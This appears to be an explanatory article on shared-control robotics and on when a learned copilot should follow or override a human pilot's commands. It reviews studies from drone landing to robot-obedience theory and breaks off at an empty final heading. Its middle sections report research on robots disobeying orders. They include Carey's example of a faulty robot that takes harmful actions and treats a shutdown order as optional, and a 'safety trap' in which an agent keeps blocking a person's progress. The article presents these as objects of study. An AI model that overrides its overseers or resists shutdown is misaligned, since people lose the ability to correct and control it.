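# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for shared control: when to follow a user's command and when to correct it

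## What it means to share control with a user

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and an automated agent together determine what a machine does. It lies between manual remote control, where the machine carries out every command as given, and full autonomy, where nobody gives commands. In the early 1970s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the name "shared control" for systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the control signals. The name "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, also in space robotics. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, treats the two names as interchangeable. Assistive robots were the most common application in those papers, followed by general object handling and medical robots.

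Landing a drone shows why people build shared-control systems. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a person landing a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, on a safe site. The person knows where to land, perhaps because of a job planned for the drone afterwards, but flies badly because the drone moves in several directions at once and responds in unfamiliar ways. An automatic controller can hold the drone steady and set it down gently, but it cannot determine which spot the person has in mind.

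The pilot is the person who gives the commands, and the copilot is the learned agent that sees each command and decides which action the machine carries out. A command is the action the pilot asks for at one time step. A time step is an intervention if the machine carries out a different action from the one commanded. The pilot also has a private goal, which the copilot cannot observe directly.

There is no need to share control when the pilot can type in the landing site and let the autopilot do the rest, but some goals arise only during the flight. Reddy (2018), in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the same research, gives the example of a pilot who is following a herd of animals with the drone's camera and switches attention to one that unexpectedly looks injured.

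### Rewards, policies and Q-values

In reinforcement learning methods, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The state is the agent's situation at one time step; for a drone, it might include position, speed and tilt. An action is what the agent does in that step, and the agent receives the reward as a result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

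Good actions often pay off late, so the agent has to weigh present rewards against future ones. It does this with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its face value. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total that follows from taking that action now and obeying a given policy π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

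Suppose a drone hovers over the edge of a landing pad, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the drone descends at once, it lands with one leg off the pad and earns a reward of 5. If it slides sideways first, it uses some battery, for a reward of −1, and can then descend onto the middle of the pad for a reward of 10. Descending at once has a Q-value of 5, and sliding has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so sliding is better. With γ = 0.5, sliding would have a Q-value of only −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the drone should descend at once.

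An action's value also depends on the policy that follows it. If whoever flies the next step is equally likely to land well (a reward of 10) or crash (a reward of −10), the expected reward of that step is 0 and the slide is worth −1. An action that is good for an expert can therefore be bad for a beginner.

An agent normally has to estimate these numbers from experience. In Q-learning, the method Reddy and colleagues build on, the agent begins with arbitrary guesses. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Over many updates, the value of a good landing spreads back to the earlier steps that led to it. Deep Q-learning stores the estimates in a neural network because a real drone has too many states for a table. Q-learning is model-free,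 meaning the agent needs no equations for how the drone moves.

All the numbers in the example are correct only if the pilot wants to land on this pad. If the pilot wants the one next to it, a perfect landing here is a failure, and both Q-values are wrong. The copilot therefore has to estimate the value of actions without knowing the pilot's goal, and the pilot's commands are its main evidence of that goal.

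### The pilot's feedback loop

That evidence is only as good as the pilot's steering, and people steer by watching what their commands do. A pilot presses left, sees the drone drift too far and eases off. If the copilot replaces "left" with "hover", the pilot sees no drift and may press harder, press something else or decide that the key is broken. The copilot learns little from any of these reactions about where the pilot wants to go. Reddy and colleagues don't let the copilot simply take the action with the highest Q-value at every step because, they argue, consistently ignoring the pilot makes the pilot's commands worse.

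For this they cite *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), in which ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In one condition, the students drove the arm with a game controller for 60 demonstrations. In the other, they drove it for 20, then watched half-speed videos of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to mark what it should have done at each moment. They never saw what their corrections would have caused. Robots trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained on demonstrations and corrections.

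That gap has more than one possible cause. One is that the robot's mistakes took it into awkward positions, and the way out of an awkward position is harder to learn than the normal route. A smaller follow-up looked at the people more directly. Five of the students each drove the arm through five demonstrations and then tried to reproduce their own controls in the video interface. The correlation between the two sets of controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement (1 would be a perfect match), so the same person gave rather different instructions in the same situation when the arm did not respond.

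The experiment supports the claim about copilots only indirectly, because no copilot overrode anyone in it. Some of the mismatch may also come from using a mouse instead of a game controller. Still, the result fits the everyday experience of trying to steer something that no longer responds to the controls.

### People who train an agent and people who use one

Once trained, the robot in the Laskey experiment worked without a human operator. In much "human-in-the-loop" research, people score an agent's behaviour or demonstrate a task, and the agent learns from them and then acts alone. This makes sense when the agent can observe everything that matters to the task and people are there to supply a missing reward function or speed up learning.

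A copilot differs because the pilot's goal, which only the pilot knows, changes from one flight to the next. Even after training with the same pilot for a year, it could have no idea where that pilot wants to land this afternoon. Reddy and colleagues make this distinction because their agent needs the person's input each time it performs the task, as well as during training. Success also requires a copilot to remain usable by the person whose commands it alters, whereas an agent that will work alone can treat its teacher's habits as noise to average out.

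### Inferring the goal first

Before 2018, the usual way to handle a private goal was to guess it and then help the pilot towards the guess. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many apparently different systems fit one description, which they named policy blending. If U is the pilot's input and P is the motion the robot predicts the pilot wants, the robot carries out

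(1 − w)U + wP

where w is the robot's share of control, from 0 for manual control to 1 for full autonomy. (They write α for this share. The 2018 rule uses the same letter for its tolerance of the pilot's commands, which runs in the other direction.) Under blending, an intervention occurs whenever w is above zero and the two motions differ, so interventions are very common and many of them are small.

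The prediction P depends on a guess about the goal. The simplest guess is the object nearest the robot's hand, but this leaves out where the hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa's better method compares the route so far with the most efficient route to each object. Say the hand has moved 5 units. Cup A is 2 units from the hand and 4 from the starting point, so a pilot who wanted A has taken a detour of 5 + 2 − 4 = 3. Cup B is 3 units from the hand and 8 from the starting point, so the detour is 5 + 3 − 8 = 0. The method gives each route a penalty and assumes that the route's probability falls exponentially as the penalty grows. If the penalty is just length and the cups were equally likely beforehand, B has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), about 95%, even though A is nearer.

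The robot must also decide how far to act on its guess. Dragan and Srinivasa set w according to the robot's confidence in that guess, which in their experiment rose as the hand approached the predicted object. They compared a timid setting, where w grew with confidence but never reached full control, with an aggressive one, where the robot took over once confidence passed a threshold. Eight students moved a robot arm by moving their own arms to reach for one of two objects. In half the tasks, the experimenters made the robot's guess wrong on purpose.

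Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess by the robot added 30.1 seconds, and the aggressive setting was 19.4 seconds slower overall, though this difference depends heavily on how often the robot guessed wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster if the robot guessed wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. When the robot guessed correctly on hard tasks, aggressive help was faster for every participant.

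When the arm set off towards the wrong object, the students moved against it, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them. Correct help also affected how people moved. They were less precise when the robot controlled most of the movement, which made their goal harder to predict. The robot's guess therefore affects the user's behaviour, which in turn affects the robot's next guess. The longer journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself, its confidence in the user and even the particular user.

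Researchers still use blending. In their 2020–2024 sample, Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 papers that blend inputs, 22 that infer an intention or goal, and 20 that use reinforcement learning.

### Helping before the goal is certain

A robot that waits until it is confident of the user's goal gives little help early on, and on a crowded table it may never become confident. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents a method that lets the robot help without settling on one goal.

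Shared autonomy can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to act on a belief, which is a set of probabilities about the hidden part. Here the full state is a pair (x, g), where x is the robot's position and g is the pilot's goal, which is assumed to stay fixed. The robot can measure x but has to infer g from the pilot's inputs. For each possible goal, a user model gives the probability of each input, assuming that people roughly minimise the cost of reaching their goal. Bayes' rule then turns the inputs into a belief b(g), raising the probability of goals that would have made those inputs likely and lowering the probability of the others.

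The robot infers the pilot's goal only from the pilot's inputs, not from its own motion. Otherwise, if the robot drifted towards a cup, the drift would count as evidence that the pilot wanted the cup, and the robot would drift further.

Solving a POMDP exactly is generally intractable. Javdani and colleagues used an approximation, hindsight optimization, which chooses actions as though the goal will become known at the next step. For each goal g they computed Q_g(x, a, u), the expected total cost of taking action a when the pilot's input is u and then acting optimally for that goal. (These are costs, so lower is better.) They then averaged over the belief:

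Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

For example, suppose there are two cups ahead of the robot's hand, one to the left and one to the right. Moving forward has a total cost of 4 whichever cup the pilot wants. Moving left has a cost of 2 if the pilot wants the left cup and 8 if the pilot wants the right one, and these costs are reversed for moving right. When the robot considers both cups equally likely, the expected cost is 4 for moving forward and 5 for moving to either side, so it moves forward and does something useful without having picked a cup. It turns left once the probability that the pilot wants the left cup exceeds two-thirds. At a probability of 0.9, moving left has an expected cost of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, compared with 4 for moving forward.

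Because the approximation assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear, the robot never acts just to gather information, for example by resisting the pilot to see what happens. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since pilots supply information all the time anyway and would probably find such probing irritating. Their cost function also discourages the robot from departing from the pilot's command by penalizing the squared difference between the command and the robot's action.

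### Faster, but not better liked

Javdani and colleagues tested the hindsight method against predict-then-blend with ten people, nine men and one woman, all with experience in robotics but new to this system. Using two joysticks, each person picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Half used the hindsight method first. The researchers didn't describe either method to the participants, but the difference was obvious from the first trial because only the hindsight method helped from the starting position.

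People were faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). They also rated it as quicker. Yet their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), where 4 was neutral. On a separate seven-point question about whether they would like to use each system, blending scored 4.90 and hindsight optimization 4.10. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study does not establish that people prefer blending. But people did not show a preference for hindsight optimization either, even though it was faster and took less input. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that people were willing to give up control for efficiency.

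The recordings suggest why opinions split. One person who liked the new method let the robot do most of the task and never pushed the joystick in one direction, because the assistance already moved the arm that way for every object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. For one of them, the researchers calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal for certain, and the person's inputs would sometimes have opposed that too. Better goal prediction would not have fixed this, because the person wanted a different route to the same object.

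Ten people is a small sample but an ordinary one for the field. Among studies with more than two participants, Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten. A later, larger experiment gives more reason to take the complaint seriously. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a robot arm with a joystick while the robot's share of control was set at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They measured sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens, with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm".

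As the robot's share of control rose, the arm took shorter paths and users' sense of agency fell. Across trials, longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). The robot had the correct goal throughout, so wrong guesses about the goal cannot explain the loss. Collier and colleagues point instead to the comparator model from cognitive science, in which people feel less in control when the outcome of an action differs noticeably from what they expected. They propose the angle between the command and the executed motion as a rough running measure of this difference, and in their data larger angles were associated with lower agency scores.

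Even so, participants sometimes chose a lot of help. In a second part of the experiment, they set the robot's share of control with a dial. About a fifth of the 192 trials averaged close to full automation, and fewer than 5% were fully manual. Just over half averaged around 50%, but that was the dial's default for every trial, which may have influenced people's choices. Participants could turn the dial before or during a trial, and in two-thirds of trials they made no change once the trial started. Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently and are most likely to depend on such an arm.

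### What these methods need to know in advance

Hindsight optimization and related methods need a model of the dynamics (what each action does to the machine), the set of goals the pilot might have, and a user model that gives the pilot's likely inputs for each goal. All three are reasonable to expect for a well-calibrated robot arm above a table with three objects on it.

Each can fail in other settings. Reddy and colleagues argue that an accurate model of the dynamics can be harder to learn than the task itself, and a drone flown over a slow network connection is a plausible example. Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to list. Even the eating aid in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, 2020) starts with a fixed list of candidates, and it steers towards each piece of food in proportion to its estimated probability that the person wants it. Bayes'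 rule can only shift probability among the items on that list, so more evidence will not help if the wanted item is missing.

The user model may be the weakest of the three, because real pilots make systematic mistakes. Dragan and Srinivasa saw people moving the robot one joint at a time, which breaks the problem into manageable parts but doesn't suit a predictor designed for efficient paths. Javdani and colleagues also assumed that people ignore the assistance when choosing their inputs, but one of their own participants relied on it and others fought it.

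Reddy and colleagues' 2018 method can work without any of the three. The copilot receives the pilot's command as an extra input alongside its sensor readings, learns Q-values from reward, and takes the action closest to the command among those with high enough Q-values.

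## A formal model of when a robot should disobey an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when overriding a person's orders can do any good, which helps in choosing a rule for overriding them. It uses a model simple enough to allow proofs. At each step, a person gives an order, which the robot sees and may either follow or override. In shared-control terms, the person is the pilot, the robot is the copilot, an order is a command, and disobedience is an intervention.

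The robot and the pilot share a reward. The model describes each action by a list of features φ, such as how fast a route is and how much it shakes the cargo. A list of weights θ, one per feature, describes the pilot's preferences, and the reward for an action is the weighted sum θᵀφ. The pilot knows the weights, but the robot knows only the features and has to estimate the weights from the pilot's orders.

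Pilots in the model make mistakes, but serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. A "noisily rational" pilot orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's Q-value under the pilot's true preferences. The pilot almost always gives the best order when β is close to 0, and the orders become close to random when β is very large.

For most of their analysis, Milli and colleagues also assume that each step is independent of the last, so an action affects only the reward at that step. They then define two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order at a given step. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward the robot can expect compared with a robot that always obeys:

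Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(pilot's order)]

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and a Δ of 0, so any robot with a positive Δ must sometimes disobey.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a drone makes the same delivery every day, and each day the pilot orders either the fast route or the smooth one. The route the pilot prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, the pilot orders the preferred route with probability e/(e + 1), about 73%. At first the drone treats both preferences as equally likely.

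On the first day, the pilot orders the fast route. The robot estimates a 73% probability that the pilot prefers it, and obeys. A second order for the fast route raises the probability to 88%. On the third day, the pilot orders the smooth route, which cancels out one of the earlier orders and brings the probability back to 73%. The fast route has an expected reward of 0.73 and the smooth route 0.27, so the robot should disobey.

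The robot disobeys the third order about 20% of the time, over all possible sequences of three orders. In 14.4% of all cases it corrects a mistake, and in 5.3% it overrides a good order because the pilot made the same mistake on both earlier days. The difference gives a Δ of about 0.09. Δ is zero on the first two days because the robot never has enough evidence to outweigh the latest order.

After many deliveries, the robot is almost certain of the pilot's preference and corrects nearly every mistake. Its obedience falls towards 73%, the share of orders that are right, and Δ rises towards 0.27, so the pilot gains more value as the robot obeys less. Milli and colleagues prove that this happens for any method whose estimate converges on the true preferences.

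A worse pilot can gain more, but the gain takes longer to arrive. With β = 2, only 62% of orders are right. Δ eventually approaches 0.38, but it is only 0.06 on the third day because the robot learns less from each order about what the pilot wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

### Why a perfect pilot should be obeyed

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the pilot is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational pilot always orders the best action, so disobeying can at best do equally well. A robot that knows its pilot is rational can rule out any preferences that would make one of the orders a mistake. The latest order is best under all the preferences that remain, so the robot doesn't need to work out which of them is correct.

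*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) drops the assumption that the pilot knows as much about the surroundings as the robot does. It models a guide dog and its handler. The handler knows which actions lead straight to the goal but can't tell which actions are harmful. The dog can, and it either carries out the order or stays put. It gains a point for refusing a harmful order and loses one for refusing any other. Even a perfectly rational handler benefits from this kind of disobedience, and the dog doesn't need to know where the handler is going.

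The scoring has a weakness that Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a state from which no harmless action ever leads to the goal. There, the dog can keep earning points by blocking harmful orders while the handler makes no progress toward the goal. They show that optimal play avoids such traps if the goal can be reached from the start, but their proof assumes that the hazards never change, which is unlikely on a road.

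### Three ways to estimate preferences

The optimal robot in the 2017 model keeps a probability for every possible set of human preferences and updates these probabilities after each order. It then acts on the posterior mean, which is the average of those preferences weighted by their probabilities. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys, because obeying is one of its options and it picks the option with the highest expected reward.

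Tracking all those probabilities takes a lot of computation in a complicated task, so Milli and colleagues consider two estimates that require less. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable set of preferences, given the orders and the robot's prior assumptions. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of preferences that makes the orders most probable, without taking prior assumptions into account.

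Suppose the drone has served many pilots, and 90% of them preferred the fast route. A new pilot, with β = 1, orders the smooth one. This order lowers the odds that the pilot prefers the fast route from 9:1 to about 3.3:1, so a robot using the posterior mean or the MAP estimate disobeys this pilot's first order, while a robot using the MLE obeys it.

Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. The MLE robot follows the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one. The proof requires an upper limit on the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always make the order slightly more probable and there would be no maximum. If any other robot that acts on estimated preferences would follow the first order, the MLE robot will too. The other two estimates don't have this guarantee.

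This initial benefit of the doubt seems useful for a copilot whose pilot has a new goal on every flight. But if the 90% figure is accurate, the new pilot probably did make a mistake, and the obedient robot repeats it. The guarantee also covers only the first order, and as orders accumulate, the MLE robot starts to disobey too.

### Misjudging how rational the pilot is

A real robot would have to guess β. Suppose the robot in the last example assumes that β is 0.25, and so treats the pilot as much more reliable. One order for the smooth route then turns odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the fast route into odds of 6 to 1 against it, and the posterior-mean robot obeys instead of disobeying.

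The MLE robot chooses the same actions whatever value of β it assumes. Milli and colleagues prove this using the fact that β enters the calculation only through the ratio θ/β. Doubling the assumed β doubles all the estimated weights, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The robot that is optimal with a correct model is therefore more sensitive to errors in β than the MLE robot, which approximates it with less computation.

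For methods that do depend on the assumed level of rationality, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating a person's rationality does more harm than underestimating it. A robot that assumes near-perfect judgement treats a person's mistake as strong evidence, and the likelihood it gives to the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises.

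The MLE is robust only to the amount of random error, but people also make systematic errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and so heads for a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes random error concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. In these simulations, using the wrong kind of model did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

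Someone who knows that the robot is learning may also behave differently in order to teach it. For example, if a robot needs to find out whether it may walk on the grass, a person who is just going somewhere might take the pavement even if the grass is allowed, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that mistaking an ordinary user for a teacher is at least as bad as the opposite mistake. They also used data from 60 people who moved through small grid worlds, some of them trying to teach a learner. Even from the people who were trying to teach, a robot that took everyone literally inferred the rewards slightly better than one that assumed they were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

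*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so better models of people lead to better inferences.

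### Preferences the robot has no feature for

A more serious problem arises when the pilot cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. A drone with no feature for noise would treat a pilot's detours around houses as mistakes and "correct" them. In some cases, the robot could never obey a particular order. If speed is the only feature, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for slow, medium and fast, a positive weight makes fast the best choice and a negative weight makes slow the best. No weight makes medium better than both, so no weight can explain an order for medium speed.

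In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and Δ could be negative, meaning the pilot would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it still approached the maximum advantage. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

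They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys all of the first few orders, and for each one it works out what the MLE robot would have done if that had been its first order. If the robot has the right features, that action should nearly always match the order. If the two differ too often, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it begins to use its own judgement. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary MLE robot when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

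The test can miss other faults. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose software confuses a good action with a bad one. During the trial period, the pilot keeps ordering the good action and the robot records it as the action it would have chosen, so the agreement looks perfect. Once the trial ends, the robot performs the bad action every time.

Carey's broader objection is that the guarantee for the optimal robot requires correct probabilities. In one of Carey's games, an action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the −50 as +54, so it takes the harmful action whatever the person orders. This happens in 5% of games and loses the person 2.5 points on average, which is more than the person can win. Adding an order to shut down doesn't help if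 the faulty robot is free to weigh it like any other order. Forcing the robot to obey that order makes the game worth playing, as long as the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the person can give it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested a related idea on a real robot arm. The robot estimates how well its best explanation accounts for what the person did, and learns less when the fit is poor. Twelve people pushed the arm to correct how it carried a cup. In half the tasks, the robot had no feature for what needed correcting. In those tasks, the new method ended up closer to the desired behaviour than a method that always trusted its explanation (p = 0.001). The difference was not significant when the robot had the right feature.

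In a separate test, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for robots with richer sets of possible preferences, since one of them will usually fit the person's guidance. Following the advice to add extra features therefore makes the robot disobey less, but also makes it harder to notice that a feature is missing.

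### What the model leaves out

The 2017 study used theorems and simulations, and nobody gave orders to a real robot. The results about perfect pilots, first orders and wrong values of β are theorems about noisily rational pilots and independent steps. The results about missing features, and the evidence that the test for them works, come from simulations with random preferences and, by default, ten actions and ten features.

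The model's most important omission for shared control is the pilot's need for feedback. In the model, the robot's response to one order does not affect the next, whereas Reddy and colleagues expect a real pilot's commands to get worse if the copilot keeps ignoring them. Disobedience can then do harm that Δ does not measure, so it would be sensible to intervene only when the expected gain is larger than the model requires.

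Independent steps are also a poor description of flying, since a drone that tilts too far is still tilted at the next step.

Finally, the robot in the model disobeys without explaining why. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should give reasons for refusing and that people should sometimes be able to overrule it. They would let a user overrule a refusal that protects only that user, but not one that protects bystanders. This approach suits a robot that receives a request every few minutes, but a copilot that adjusts a drone's thrust many times a second has no time to explain each change.

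### A benchmark for robots that refuse

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym to study refusals with an explanation. At each step, the robot receives a command, a noisy estimate of its risk, and readings of the simulated person's mood and trust. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, with an expression of concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the risk estimate. The reward weights safety most, then task progress, then social effects such as trust.

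To model people's reactions, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants saw one randomly chosen response to each request and rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it refused and suggested something safer. All ten requests were clearly dangerous, so the study did not measure how people feel about a robot that refuses a reasonable request.

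They then trained four robots with versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. One version has a memory. The masked version blocks certain actions, such as complying when the risk is high, and the Lagrangian version adjusts the penalty for harm during training to keep harm within a set limit. They tested each robot first with the types of simulated people it had trained with, then in a stress test with unfamiliar types, noisier risk estimates and other changes. Each cell in the table gives the result for familiar conditions, followed by the result for the stress test.

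| Robot | Risky commands obeyed with harmful results | Refusals per episode | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Masked PPO | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

For comparison, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold did so on 25.8%. Masking had the lowest harm rate in both conditions, but the abstract's claim that it "eliminates" unsafe compliance is too strong. The measure is also lenient, because it leaves out risky commands that the robot obeyed without causing harm.

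Removing the robot's ability to ask questions and propose alternatives raised harm under familiar conditions from 1.7% to 5.0% for standard PPO. The F1 score, which measures how well the robot's refusals matched the cases where refusal was justified, fell from 0.81 to 0.46 (1 would be a perfect match).

The trust figures deserve more caution. They come from equations that Kuzmenko and Shvai fitted to the questionnaire, and in those equations an explanation automatically raises trust. No person interacted with these robots. Under familiar conditions, the simulated people's trust averaged at least 0.94, well above the 0.70 that the benchmark treats as balanced, even though the robots refused 14 or more times per episode.

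## The threshold and nearest-action rule of 2018

When a copilot has no time to explain its corrections, they must leave the pilot able to steer. The copilot of Reddy and colleagues discards every action whose Q-value is too far below the highest, then takes the remaining action most similar to the pilot's command. If the command itself remains, the copilot carries it out unchanged.

The rule needs Q-values, and most of the method is for learning them with a person at the controls. The main test bed was Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player brings a spacecraft down between two flags. The player can steer left, steer right or do neither, with the main engine on or off, which makes six possible actions. Before each attempt, the game moves the flags to a random position that the player can see but the copilot can't.

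### The command as an observation

At each step, the copilot receives eight numbers: two each for the lander's position and velocity, one for its angle, one for how fast it is turning, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. It also receives the pilot's current command. Reddy and colleagues write the combined observation as s̃ = (s, u), where s is the sensor readings and u is the information from the pilot. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes s̃ as input and estimates a Q-value for each of the six actions.

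The copilot treats the pilot's command as one more sensor reading. It learns from training that "left" probably means the flags are on the left, because moving left after a "left" command often earned a reward. Suppose that in a certain position, the flags were on the left in 80% of the cases where the pilot pressed left. If moving left is worth 100 when the flags are there and −50 when they aren't, the Q-value of moving left should settle near 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. Hindsight optimization computes the same kind of average from an explicit list of goals and their probabilities, but the copilot has no such list and never calculates the 80% separately.

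The command therefore changes the Q-values and is also the standard against which the rule measures similarity. If the pilot presses right in the same position, the copilot has different Q-values and a different command to stay close to.

Earlier commands also contain information about the goal, and a network with memory could use them. Reddy and colleagues found that a copilot without memory worked better on their tasks, but they expect that inferring a pilot's intentions will generally require memory. A pilot heading left may tap right to slow down, and a copilot that sees only the tap could mistake it for a change of destination.

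### A reward in two parts

The copilot can't calculate the whole reward, because success depends on the pilot's private goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore split it:

R(s, a, s′) = R_general(s, a, s′) + R_feedback(s, a, s′)

The general part covers what any pilot would presumably want, and the computer calculates it at every step. In Lunar Lander, it penalizes speed and tilt. The feedback part depends on the pilot's private goal. The copilot doesn't know the formula for this part and only observes its value, for example when the pilot presses a button after an attempt to indicate success or failure. In the game, the feedback was a large positive reward for landing at the right site and a large negative one for crashing or flying out of bounds.

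An attempt can last 1,000 steps, so the copilot can learn very little from feedback at the end about which steps were good. The general part of the reward lets it learn from every step, and it can learn to stay upright long before it first lands in the right place. However, the Q-values then also reflect the designer's idea of good flying. If the reward penalizes speed, the copilot will tend to give a fast descent a lower value even when the pilot wants one.

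### Learning between attempts

Deep Q-learning usually updates the neural network after every step. Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per step, and an update in that time can make the controls lag, disrupting the feedback loop the method is supposed to protect. Reddy and colleagues instead use neural fitted Q-iteration, which saves all the updates for the end of each episode (one attempt at the task).

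During an episode, the copilot only acts and keeps records. Each record contains the observation s̃, the action a that the machine carried out, the reward r and the next observation s̃′. When the episode ends, the computer draws random batches of records from memory, including records of earlier episodes, and adjusts the network to bring each Q(s̃, a) closer to a target:

y = r + γ Q̂(s̃′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s̃′, a)

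Q̂ is an older copy of the network, replaced at regular intervals. The current network selects the action a*, and the older copy estimates that action's value. This technique, double Q-learning, reduces overestimation, which occurs because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

Q-learning is also "off-policy", which means it can learn the value of acting one way from records of acting another way. The copilot can therefore share control from the first episode, using the same threshold rule during and after training, and learn from whatever it and the user did.

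Training with simulated pilots still took between 236 and 800 episodes, more than most people would be willing to fly. Reddy and colleagues pretrained the copilot without a pilot, then fine-tuned it on data from a real person. In their simulations, having no pilot means the command is always "do nothing". A copilot can learn to fly level and touch down gently under these conditions, but nothing it observes depends on where the flags are, so it has to learn the link between commands and goals during the later training with a pilot.

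For a real drone, pretraining used a very simple simulator that treated the drone as a single point with perfect sensors, perfect execution of every speed command, and no wind or other outside forces. This requires much less than an accurate model of the dynamics, since fine-tuning on the real drone can correct what the simulator gets wrong.

### Versions for known goals and known pilots

Most of the experiments used the version described so far, in which the designers don't know the possible goals or how the pilot behaves. Reddy and colleagues also give two versions that use such knowledge when it is available, and neither needs a model of the dynamics.

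In the first case, the designers know the set of possible goals but have no model of the pilot. A separate network with memory, trained on data from the pilot, predicts the goal from all the states and commands so far. The copilot then receives the predicted goal as u, in place of the raw command.

In the second case, the designers also know how the pilot tends to behave for each goal. They can then use Bayes' rule to infer the most probable goal, and the estimate improves with each command. Reddy and colleagues model the pilot by training another Q-function that takes the goal as an input and assuming that pilots favour commands with high values.

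Knowing the goals also means the feedback reward can be high when the machine reaches the goal and zero otherwise, so nobody has to press a button. However, both versions give the copilot a single best guess, so it can't distinguish a goal that is 51% likely from one that is 99% likely. The raw-command version avoids this problem.

All of them choose the final action by the same rule, and they all compare it with the pilot's actual command.

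### The rule itself

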